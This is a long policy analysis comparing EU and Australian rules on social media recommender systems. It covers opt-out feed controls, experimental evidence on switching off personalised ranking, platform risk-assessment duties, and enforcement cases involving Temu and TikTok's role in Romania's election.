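There is a case for reminding users of their ranking choice, since someone who switched a year ago may have forgotten and might wonder why the app seems so quiet. A yearly reminder would solve this without changing the setting, and would hardly be a nuisance. Frequent reminders could be a problem, because Article 25 of the DSA lists repeated requests among the practices on which guidelines may be issued.

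The Amsterdam order protects a user's choice when they close the app or move around inside it. According to CADE's account of the ruling, the choice stays in place until the user changes it. This should also cover a new phone or an app update, but a good rule would list those cases, because a company can always describe a lost setting as a technical fault. In Australia, permanence so far rests on ministers' statements, including Wells's promise that platforms will have to "respect that choice", so the word "enduring" needs to be in the rules.

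The Australian plan may also cover less of each app. It concerns the default feed, which Wells described as what people see when they open the app, while Article 38 covers every recommender system on the platform. An Australian who opts out might open Instagram to posts from friends, then tap the Reels tab and get personalised videos again. But the plan is stronger in that every user would be asked to choose, whereas a European user may never learn that the option exists.

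Neither law sets a maximum number of taps for switching feeds. A limit would be easy to check, but a company could meet it by putting the control one tap away under a vague name such as "content preferences". Regulators would learn more from watching ordinary people try to use the control. The rules could require a platform to ask a few hundred users to switch feeds and to report how many managed it within a minute. Technology companies routinely run tests like this for features they want people to find. A prominent switch takes up space on a small screen, and people will sometimes press it by accident, but they can undo that with one more tap.

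### A checklist for judging a control

Anyone with a phone can do most of these checks. The sixth needs two sock-puppet accounts, which are fictitious accounts used to observe what a platform shows a given kind of user.

1. Open each feed in the app and look for the switch. Count the taps, and note whether the label makes clear what will change.
2. Repeat this for short videos, search and comments. In the EU, a very large platform needs an option for each recommender system.
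3. Switch to the alternative, then move to another section and back. Close the app, reopen it the next day, and check again after an update and on a second device.
4. Count the taps needed to switch back. If it is much easier to turn personalisation on than off, the design is steering people.
5. Close the pop-up without answering and see which feed opens. That feed is the default, whatever the company calls it.
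6. Have both accounts follow the same people, but use one to watch and reply to quarrels for a week. Then open the alternative feed on both at the same moment. If the order differs, and keeps differing when you repeat the test, the ranking probably uses behaviour.
7. Look for posts from strangers in a feed that is supposed to contain only followed accounts.
8. Keep using the alternative for a month and record how often the app asks you to change your mind.
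9. Ask the company what share of users who tried the alternative were still using it a month later, and how many of the others left it through a reset. Outsiders cannot work this out, and a regulator may have to demand the figures.

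## What happens when personalised ranking is switched off

In several large experiments, researchers switched off personalised ranking or changed what it rewards. People who lost the personalised feed tended to use the app less, but their political attitudes barely changed. Most of these experiments took place in the United States and measured political outcomes. Australia's lawmakers were more concerned with addictive design and harm to children, on which there is much less evidence.

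### The Facebook and Instagram trial

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of outside academics run experiments on its users. In one, Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, and colleagues recruited about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users. They randomly assigned some to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the rest kept the personalised feed. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and *Science* published the results in 2023.

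People with a time-ordered feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and about 11% less on Instagram than people with the personalised feed. They also liked, commented and shared less. Some of the lost time moved to other platforms. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), people with the time-ordered feed spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours).

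When personalised ranking was switched off on Facebook, uncivil posts fell by almost half, and posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%. But posts from sources the researchers classed as untrustworthy rose from about 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.

None of this had a measurable effect on political attitudes. The team looked mainly at affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The estimated effect was zero, give or take about 0.03 standard deviations. (A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) Guess said in a statement from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) that ranking substantially shapes people's experience on the platforms, but that the team found "limited evidence" of an effect on attitudes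 and behaviour elsewhere.

Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or just under 0.03 a year, so the trial's margin of 0.03 is roughly one year's growth. The trial therefore ruled out an effect much larger than that, but not a smaller one that builds up over a decade of use, because the surveys measured attitudes after about six weeks on average.

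The result also depends on which posts go into the time-ordered feed. Facebook's version included posts from groups and pages as well as friends. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. This matters for Australia, where the rules on the default feed may allow or exclude reshared posts and groups.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

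The people who kept the personalised feed were supposed to show what Facebook is normally like, but Facebook was not operating normally in late 2020. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed during the trial to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess's paper did not report these changes.

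Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election, in a period that overlapped with the trial. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the personalised feed's advantage on misinformation.

As a rough calculation, suppose the time-ordered feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts. Guess's team found 40.9% fewer in the personalised feed, or about 59. If the emergency measures had cut that number by 24% for the whole trial, the normal personalised feed would have contained about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). The time-ordered feed would then have had 29% more untrustworthy posts than the personalised feed, instead of 69% more.

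So the effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction. The calculation is crude because the measures began partway through the trial and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that election misinformation may have surged at the same time.

*Science* published their criticism in September 2024 with an editorial saying that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The finding on time spent seems more reliable, because if the emergency measures made the personalised feed duller, the normal gap in time spent would be wider than the one Guess's team measured.

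### Turning the algorithm on and off at X

An experiment on X suggests why removing an algorithm may have little effect even if the algorithm matters. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to stay on either X's personalised "For you" tab or its time-ordered "Following" tab for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They could do this without the company's help because X already let users choose between the two tabs. The main sample was 4,965 active users in the United States.

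Before the trial, 3,759 participants used the personalised feed and 1,206 used the time-ordered one. The researchers randomly assigned feeds within each group, so they could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, switching to the personalised one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people already on the personalised feed, switching it off had no measurable effect on their views, and their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

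Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by whom people followed. The personalised feed promoted posts from conservative activists, and users who gained it started following those activists. These follows remain when the ranking changes. After seven weeks, these users' time-ordered feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on time order throughout. A following feed can therefore still reflect some of the old algorithm's choices.

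Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the time-ordered feed react differently to recommendations. The team adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics and still found the difference, but it could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The direction of the political shift is also specific to X in 2023, and another company's ranking might shift people's views in a different direction or not at all.

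If the explanation about follows is right, the effect of opting out depends on when a user does it. Someone who opts out after eight years keeps a list of followed accounts that the recommender helped to build, while someone who opts out on the day they join builds that list without much help from it. The Australian government has said platforms must put the choice to both new and existing users, which would probably make more difference for new ones. A tool to review or clear followed accounts might also help existing users.

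### Ranking by something other than engagement

Turning personalisation off is only one alternative to ranking by engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of ordering posts on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the top ten posts from the personalised feed and the ten newest posts from followed accounts for each of 806 users, then asked the users about each post without saying which feed it came from.

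Posts in the personalised feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users rated the feed's posts slightly higher overall (0.06) but its political posts lower (0.18). Twitter's internal tests showed that the personalised feed kept people on the site longer, so people were apparently spending time on political posts they said they did not want.

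The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the personalised feed, mainly because it removed posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The third feed drew on only about 20 posts per user, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

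A more targeted approach keeps the personalised feed but moves hostile political posts down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension with 1,256 X users in the United States during the 2024 campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, and the extension reordered the feed as the page loaded. After three days of normal use, the trial changed people's feeds for seven days.

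One experiment cut exposure to the hostile posts by about 91%, and participants rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and participants rated the opposing party 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each shift equals about three years of change in American polarisation. Both measured shifts have wide margins of error, and the effect of cutting hostile posts could be as small as 0.15 degrees. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the trial.

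Whether a company would adopt such a ranking depends partly on how much it reduces use of the platform. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the published version found that people with the cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

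*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a longer test. Researchers assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five alternative rankings or to the platform's own for six months during and after the 2024 US election. They report that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. If that result holds up, companies have a weaker commercial excuse for not trying these rankings.

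### Sleep, addiction and wellbeing

Australia's rules target a different set of harms, which few feed trials have measured. Gauthier and colleagues did ask about life satisfaction, and found that turning X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing.

Experiments in which people quit social media platforms altogether give some idea of how large an effect to expect. In the same 2020 project with Meta, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, and paid some to stay off the platform for six weeks. Those who left Facebook scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The gain for Instagram was about 0.04. An earlier study of a four-week break from Facebook, in 2018, found a gain of 0.09.

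Switching feeds is a much milder change than quitting. If the benefit were proportional to time saved, cutting Facebook use by 21% would improve that index by about 0.21 × 0.06, or 0.013 standard deviations. A simple trial would need roughly 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, although surveying everyone beforehand would reduce the number. A null result from a few thousand people is therefore weak evidence about wellbeing.

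The assumption that harm is proportional to time spent could be wrong in either direction. Time spent on posts that keep somebody awake at one in the morning may do far more harm than the average minute, but an endless feed of followed accounts might keep the same person awake just as long. A small number of people who struggle to stop scrolling could also benefit greatly even if the average benefit is small.

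Platforms can measure late-night use directly. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), researchers boosted reminder videos in users' recommendations for a week and then tracked both total app use and night use. The Australian government would learn more about sleep from a similar trial of a feed switch than from any of the political experiments.

### How many people would switch, and what it adds up to

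When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 24% were using X's time-ordered feed and 76% were using the personalised default. The 24% is probably higher than it would be in a general population. The sample included only people who used X at least several times a month, and those who had chosen time order were a little older, used X more often and were more likely to use it for hard news. The time-ordered feed was also a visible tab in the app, which is easier to find than an option in a menu.

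Most users are expected to keep personalised ranking on. Platformer's *How chronological feeds build trust* starts from the view that almost everyone prefers personalisation, and The New Daily (2026) reports that communications minister Anika Wells said plenty of Australians like the algorithm and will keep it.

The effect on the whole platform is approximately the share of people who opt out multiplied by how much each of them cuts their use. The table applies the reductions from the Meta trial, assuming that people who opt out use the app as much as everybody else does:

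| Share of users who opt out | Fall in total time if each cuts use by 21% (Facebook) | Fall in total time if each cuts use by 11% (Instagram) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 24% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 8.4% | 4.4% |

Suppose the average user spends 30 minutes a day on the app. Someone who opts out of personalised ranking spends just over six minutes less. If 5% opt out, the average across all users falls by 19 seconds, and if 40% do, it falls by two and a half minutes. Moving from 5% to 40% changes the average more than the difference between Facebook and Instagram does, so the default and the wording of the question are very important.

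If the 5% who opt out are heavy users who spend twice the average time on the app, the Facebook figure doubles to 2.1%. It is also unclear whether people who choose a following feed would cut their use by as much as people whom researchers assigned to one. Some would switch to see their friends' posts and might use the app as much as before or more, while others would switch to cut down. Time that moves to TikTok or YouTube also counts as a saving in the table, although that shift does little to improve sleep.

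### What the trials leave out

Most of the experiments lasted weeks. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, a trial designed for Generation Z, reduced personalised feeds for only 14 days and followed participants for another week. Companies, creators and users' habits take longer than that to adjust.

Guess, Milli and Piccardi and their colleagues also admitted only people aged 18 or over, and the average age in the X trial was about 50. The results are therefore a weak guide to the effects on 16-year-olds, who may have less control over when they stop and have probably never used social media without recommendations.

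Network effects are harder to account for. In an ordinary trial, one person's feed changes while their friends keep the personalised one, so the friends still find posts through the algorithm and share them. Iyer gives this as a possible reason why the Meta trial found no effect on attitudes. If only 5% of Australians opt out, conditions will be much like those in the trial, but if 40% do, creators and politicians may start to write for the following feed, and the experiments cannot show what would happen then.

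Simulation can partly show what happens without personalised ranking. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts from politicians and news outlets each user sees, and another determines whether the user reposts them. After fitting both parts to real data month by month, the researchers replaced the platform's ranking with chronological order and ran the model again.

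In every month Pisani and colleagues simulated, putting everyone on the time-ordered feed spread users' attention across more accounts and increased the overlap between the audiences of different camps. Engagement fell modestly. They also designed a ranking that raised engagement while improving both attention spread and audience overlap, but its gains on those two measures were only about a tenth as large as those from time order.

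These results show how switching to a chronological feed could affect public debate without changing any individual's survey answers. But the model assumes that politicians and outlets would not change their posts, whereas a party's social media team would notice within days that chronological order rewards frequent posting. The model also tends to overstate how divided the audiences are initially.

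### Is an off switch the wrong fix?

In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, the Australian media researchers Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) welcome the duty of care but object to the government's emphasis on turning off "the algorithm". They argue that no single algorithm exists to turn off, because platforms also use software to remove spam, place advertisements and demote harmful posts. A following feed has its own rules for including and ordering posts. People also need some help with the volume of material, even from accounts they follow.

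In their view, regulators should ask what a recommender optimises for and whose interests that serves. They cite YouTube, which by its own account works with outside experts to limit how often teenagers see material that is harmless once but may be harmful when seen repeatedly, such as endless make-up videos. They doubt that a choice between two feeds designed by the platform gives users much power, and would prefer feeds that favour the accounts a person values most or let users change the ranking goals.

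The experiments partly support rules on what companies optimise for. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about their opponents by moving a particular kind of post, whereas replacing the whole feed with time order on Facebook or X did not. In the simulation, however, time order did far more to reduce the division of audiences than the ranking designed to keep engagement up. Rules on what companies optimise for would also be harder to write and check than a rule requiring a switch.

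Other experts object that the switch is too weak. Dali Kaafar, a cyber security professor quoted by Macquarie University, called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea" because the platform keeps profiling people who leave the recommended feed. Kaafar would make the safer setting the default and limit what ranking systems may optimise for. The table above supports the point about defaults, since total use barely changes when few people opt out.

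Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, expects the choice to protect people from misleading health claims, according to Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026). The Facebook trial gives some reason for doubt, because untrustworthy content increased when posts appeared in chronological order. The effect may be different for health claims than for political news, but people who follow a wellness influencer will still see that influencer's posts after opting out. Angus and Nagappa make the same point about rage bait and misogyny in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*.

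Angus and Nagappa still support giving people the option to switch off personalised ranking, because it gives them back some control over what directs their attention. They would also let users choose among feeds made by other people and organisations, as Bluesky, a smaller social network, already does. Angus, Burgess and Third also call user choice sensible, so the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. They object mainly to treating a switch as the answer to harms it may not reduce.

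People may deserve the choice to switch off personalised ranking even if doing so reduces no harm, just as they can leave a mailing list without a trial showing that it benefits them. On this view, low take-up isn't a failure if people knew about the option and could easily use it. But if ministers also count the switch as a safety measure, they will need evidence that it improves sleep or reduces compulsive use. Otherwise, a company could point to its switch when a regulator asks what it has done about either problem.

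## Assessing and reducing the risks of a ranking system

Most users keep the personalised feed even when they can switch it off, so both laws also require companies to work out what harm their services may cause and to reduce it.

### The EU's assessment

Article 34 of the DSA requires every very large platform to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks in the EU. The first assessment is due four months after designation, and the platform must repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before it launches "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on them.

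The assessment must cover four groups of risk:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media freedom, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

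For each risk, the company must consider whether its recommender system, moderation, terms and conditions, advertising system or use of data contributes. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. It then judges how severe and probable each risk is.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks found. It lists 11 kinds of measure, including testing and adapting recommender systems, but leaves the choice to the company. The company must also consider how a measure affects users' rights. For instance, if a platform demotes every post that mentions suicide, it will also demote posts by people looking for help.

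The DSA does not define "critical impact", so companies and the Commission can disagree about which launches need a risk assessment first. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching and liking videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing their risks. It suspended them within days and in August 2024 made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of its AI system Grok before adding it to the platform. It also widened an older investigation to include X's move to a recommender system based on Grok. A large enough change to ranking can therefore attract the Commission's attention even if the app looks the same.

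### Australia's assessment

Under the Australian Government's September exposure draft, a provider must assess in writing the risk of harm that its service poses in Australia. The assessment must identify:

- all reasonably foreseeable risks;
- the content, design features and other systems that give rise to them;
- the people they may affect;
- how likely and how severe they are.

The provider must also record each measure it has taken or proposes, how effective it expects the measure to be, the basis for that expectation, and how long the measure will last and remain effective. The DSA requires measures to be effective but has no comparable list of what providers must record. Under the Australian wording, a company that claims a bedtime reminder will cut late-night scrolling must record its reasons, and a regulator can later compare them with the results.

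The draft requires an assessment every year and before any change that "could introduce new or additional risks", a much lower threshold than the DSA's "likely to have a critical impact". The final threshold may be higher, since Smalley says the law as passed covers major design changes that create new harms. The Commissioner could also shorten the interval between assessments or set benchmarks for companies to use.

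The draft also requires providers to take "effective measures as necessary to address those assessments". Like the assessment requirement, this one omits the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". A court might read them in, because the requirement is part of a duty that contains them. If it did not, a provider that took every reasonable step could still be in breach because the steps did not work.

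### Who and what each duty protects

The main Australian duty, to ensure a safe online environment, has three parts in the draft. The first is to protect everyone in Australia from seriously harmful material and conduct, such as child sexual abuse, incitement to violence, encouragement of suicide and support for terrorism. The second is to also protect children, meaning anyone under 18, from harms such as pornography, bullying, material that encourages disordered eating or hostility towards women, and harm from design features. The third, for under-16s on social media, is to ensure that design features with "negative behavioural impacts" do not operate at all.

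The minister gave up the power to add to these lists, so extending them takes an Act of Parliament, according to *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer in The Point, a publication of the Australia Institute think tank. The list for children still ends with an open category for other material or conduct that may cause them serious harm. The government also added "excluded material", which platforms have no obligation to suppress. It includes journalism, academic research, film and television, and public health information.

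The draft also provides that harm can come from a combination of material and conduct. A recommender system can cause such harm by showing someone 200 dieting videos that would each be harmless alone. An exclusion that applies item by item is poorly suited to this kind of harm. If a feed fills a distressed 16-year-old's evening with news reports about suicide, each report is journalism, so the company would probably have no duty to suppress any of them. It might still have a duty to deal with the feature that shows them one after another.

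None of the Australian lists mentions elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. UTS criticised this gap, but conceded that an assessment of "all reasonably foreseeable risks" could conceivably cover risks in these areas, and noted that platforms' systems are widely acknowledged to contribute to them. It was pessimistic about a broader duty because conservative parties were attacking even the narrow protections on free-speech grounds.

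Those attacks help explain the government's choice. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* objected that the draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech, news and political debate. The government had already lost this argument in November 2024, when it abandoned a separate bill on misinformation, which covered harm to elections, because it did not have the votes in the Senate.

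The narrow list is also easier to defend in court. Australia has no bill of rights, but the High Court has held since 1992 that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and a law that burdens this freedom needs a strong justification. A duty to protect people from child abuse material is easy to justify, but a duty to protect "civic discourse" is harder, particularly when a government regulator enforces it against the platforms on which people criticise the government.

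If Australia imposed the DSA's list of risks on almost every online service, the gardening club's volunteer might have to write about the website's effect on media pluralism. The government could have avoided this by keeping the narrow duty for everyone and adding election and rights risks for the largest platforms. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the statutory review called for obligations matched to a service's reach and risk, which would have supported this approach. The review also expected that a duty of care would bring Australian law closer to overseas laws and so cut costs for international companies. In Australia, a company could reuse much of its EU work on risks to children but would not need to submit the chapters on elections.

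### What "reasonably practicable" means

The Australian standard comes from workplace safety law. In a 1949 case about a coal miner who died under an unsupported stretch of tunnel roof, an English court held that the mine's owner had to take a precaution unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Australia's work safety laws use the same idea, and the draft duty of care follows their wording closely.

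A provider first considers how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the provider knows or ought to know about it, and what suitable ways of reducing it are available. It must do this before considering cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The draft adds users' privacy as a factor to weigh in the same way. A messaging service could use this to resist scanning everyone's private photographs. Johnson and Ambrose still warned that the bill's enforcement powers threatened encryption.

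The word "grossly" makes the Australian test stricter for platforms than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a measure would cost a platform A$3 million a year and prevent harm that an economist values at A$2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure. Under the Australian test, the platform would probably have to adopt it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. Courts have not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

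It is less clear what counts as a cost. Lowering a ranking weight takes very little engineering, and the main expense is the advertising revenue lost when people close the app sooner. If courts count all of that revenue, the most profitable harmful features will be the hardest to challenge. Work safety regulators disregard a duty-holder's capacity to pay, but losing revenue is different from being unable to pay. No court has yet applied the standard to a feed.

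Cost was still part of the test when the bill reached the Senate. The Senate committee's report of 20 November discusses cost and privacy as matters to take into account under a separate section, 26A. Four days later, Labor and the Greens struck a deal whose reported terms mention neither. So cost very probably still counts under the law as passed, although the Senate could have changed the "grossly disproportionate" wording.

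The EU's requirement that measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" leads to a similar weighing, but without the tilt towards safety that the word "grossly" adds. The DSA's preamble also refers to the provider's economic capacity, so the EU can expect more of a rich company. This makes little difference for most very large platforms, because their owners are among the richest companies in the world.

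### Raising the weight on watch time for 16- and 17-year-olds

Suppose a very large video platform with its European headquarters in Ireland plans to give predicted watch time more weight when it ranks videos for 16- and 17-year-olds, so that they stay longer. These users are old enough to have accounts in Australia but are still children under both laws.

In this invented example, the score is the predicted chance of a like plus a weight multiplied by the predicted minutes of viewing. The company plans to raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.3. The software is choosing between two videos for a 17-year-old:

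| | Chance of a like | Predicted minutes watched | Score at weight 0.1 | Score at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's band rehearsal | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Stranger's crash diet | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The diet video ranks above the rehearsal once the weight exceeds 0.15. Nobody at the company has decided to promote crash diets, and reviewers who looked only for posts that break the platform's rules would probably find nothing wrong with the change.

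Under the Australian draft, the company has to assess this change before making it, because showing more diet videos to teenagers is plainly an additional risk. In the EU, the company could argue that altering one weight for one age group is routine tuning and not a new "functionality". The Commission could reply that the DSA names the design of recommender systems as a source of risk, and that a change affecting millions of minors is critical. If the company's view prevailed, it could wait until its annual assessment to assess the change, so a change made in October might not be assessed until the following August. On the timetable of the first EU round, the public would read about it 15 months after that, by which time every user who was 16 or 17 at the launch would be an adult.

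The low Australian threshold could also require an assessment for each of the many ranking experiments that large platforms run at once, since each could add some risk. The draft appears to require the assessment before the experiment starts, even though an experiment on 1% of users is the best way to find out how much harm a change does. A sensible company would write one assessment for a class of small trials, with limits on their size and length and a rule for stopping them early. The Commissioner's guidelines could endorse that approach.

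The Australian and EU lists of risks both cover wellbeing, so a company would have to consider lost sleep, compulsive use and exposure to material about disordered eating or self-harm. The Australian draft would also require it to name the recommender and the endless feed as the features responsible, and to identify who is most exposed, such as teenagers who already have an eating disorder.

The EU assessment also covers privacy, because predicting watch time requires detailed records of what minors watch. It includes elections because 16-year-olds can vote nationally in Austria and Malta, and several other member states let them vote in European elections. If long, angry political videos hold attention, first-time voters would see more of them under the new weight. An Australian assessment could omit the election risk, partly because the voting age there is 18.

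To reduce the risk, the company could drop the plan, exclude dieting and self-harm topics from the higher weight, or apply the old weight after 10 pm. Suppose it tests the evening rule and finds that 10% of these users are on the app between midnight and 5 am under the old weight, 13% under the new one, and 10.5% under the new one with the evening rule. The rule removes 2.5 of the 3 extra percentage points. Under the Australian draft, the company would record that figure, describe the trial behind it and state how long it expects the effect to last. It should acknowledge that the trial measured app use, not sleep, since some teenagers may have moved to another app.

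The Australian test of what is reasonably practicable is particularly difficult for this company. The surest way to avoid the added risk is to leave the weight unchanged, which would cost the company only revenue it has never earned. To justify the change, it would have to make the difficult argument that giving up this revenue is grossly disproportionate to the risk to teenagers' sleep.

| | EU | Australia (exposure draft) |
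|---|---|---|
| When the company must assess | Yearly, and beforehand only if a critical impact is likely | Yearly, and before any change that could add risk |
| Risks it must cover | Minors' wellbeing, illegal content, rights, elections | Foreseeable harm, with the duty centred on listed material and, for children, design features |
| What it must do | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Take effective measures and record the evidence for them |
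| How long it keeps the records | At least three years | At least six years |
| Who sees them | The Commission, the Irish coordinator and auditors, then the public in edited form | The Commissioner, within 30 days of asking |

The 16- and 17-year-olds themselves would not hear about the change under either law's assessment rules.

### What the published EU assessments contain

The largest platforms published their first risk assessments in November 2024. The DSA requires publication within three months of an independent audit, so the first 19 platforms' assessments, from August 2023, were about 15 months old when they came out. Companies may remove confidential information and details that could weaken a service's security.

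Most of the reports use a method common in corporate risk management. The company rates the severity and probability of each risk before any safeguards, lists its safeguards, and then gives a lower rating for the risk that remains. Suppose a company scores eating-disorder content at 4 out of 5 for severity and 4 for probability, and multiplies them to get 16. It then describes its moderation team, content rules and a parental control, and lowers probability to 2, which reduces the score to 8. That reduction depends entirely on how much the safeguards lowered probability. Outsiders cannot check this unless the company publishes a measurement, such as the share of teenagers' views that went to eating-disorder videos before and after the safeguards were introduced.

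The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of European campaign groups, reviewed the first round of reports in March 2025. It found some useful disclosures but concluded that the reports focused on what users post and neglected risks from design, including recommender systems. It also found little data on whether the safeguards worked and little sign that companies had consulted the people affected. These are serious failings because the law is meant to address more than individual posts.

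Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar, raises a more basic objection in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (2025). She argues that whether a feed damages public debate is a political question that people reasonably disagree about, and that the DSA lets companies present it as a technical one that their compliance staff can settle. Better data would not answer this objection. Legislators could partly answer it by deciding more themselves, for example by banning a particular practice, but they would lose the flexibility that attracted them to risk assessment.

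The companies have some excuse, since they had no template for the first round of assessments and the Commission had set no common measurements. Publishing evidence of harm is also risky, because regulators and people who want to sue the company can use it. In November 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, published its first yearly overview of the main systemic risks and the measures against them. The overview can help companies compare methods, but it relies heavily on what they choose to report.

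Australia's draft avoids the publicity problem by having companies give their assessments to the Commissioner on request. Companies might write more frankly for a regulator than for the press. But the law as passed also lets users sue, and litigants may try to obtain the assessments in court, so company lawyers will probably edit them with that in mind.

### Temu's weak assessment

In July 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Temu had failed to assess properly the risk of illegal products on its marketplace. Its investigators had made test purchases and found that EU shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke the rules, including baby toys and small electronics. Temu's October 2024 assessment had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace, which the Commission considered might have led to inadequate safeguards.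 The findings were not a ruling, and Temu was entitled to reply to them.

Temu could have produced its own figure fairly cheaply. If a marketplace bought 400 baby toys, chosen at random in proportion to how often customers see them, and found that 60 were unsafe, it could estimate that unsafe toys make up 15% of baby toy views, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The sample needs to reflect views because ranking decides which listings customers see. Unsafe toys might make up 1% of listings but 15% of views if they are cheap and the recommender system favours cheap products. A marketplace could not detect that difference from an industry average or a count of listings.

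This kind of case suits a regulator because an investigator can buy a toy and check whether it meets the safety rules. Sampling videos is harder because people would need to agree on what counts as harmful, and every viewer's feed is different. Even so, a platform that has never measured how often its teenage users see crash-diet videos has little basis for claiming that the risk is low.

### TikTok and the Romanian election

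Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his campaign had run on TikTok. Romania's president released intelligence documents describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

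The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data and, on 17 December, opened formal proceedings. It is examining how TikTok managed the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would manipulate its recommender system, and how it handled political advertising and paid political content. It is also examining whether TikTok dealt diligently with the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections, which Article 34 requires companies to consider.

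A network of accounts can exploit ranking to spread a video to voters, even if the network itself reaches few of them. When a video is new, the recommender system has little data about it, so early likes, comments and complete views have a large effect on its predictions. A few thousand accounts reacting within minutes can make a video look popular enough for the system to show it to real people. If some of those people also watch to the end, their genuine reactions keep the video spreading after the network stops.

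TikTok could discount reactions from accounts that behave alike, or slow the spread of political videos until someone has checked them. Either measure could hold back a real grassroots campaign, which also begins with a burst of enthusiasm from a small group, and slowing its videos protects politicians who are already well known. The Commission's election guidelines, published in April 2024, recommend reducing the prominence of disinformation while giving users meaningful control over their feeds, but a platform cannot use them to determine which bursts of enthusiasm are real.

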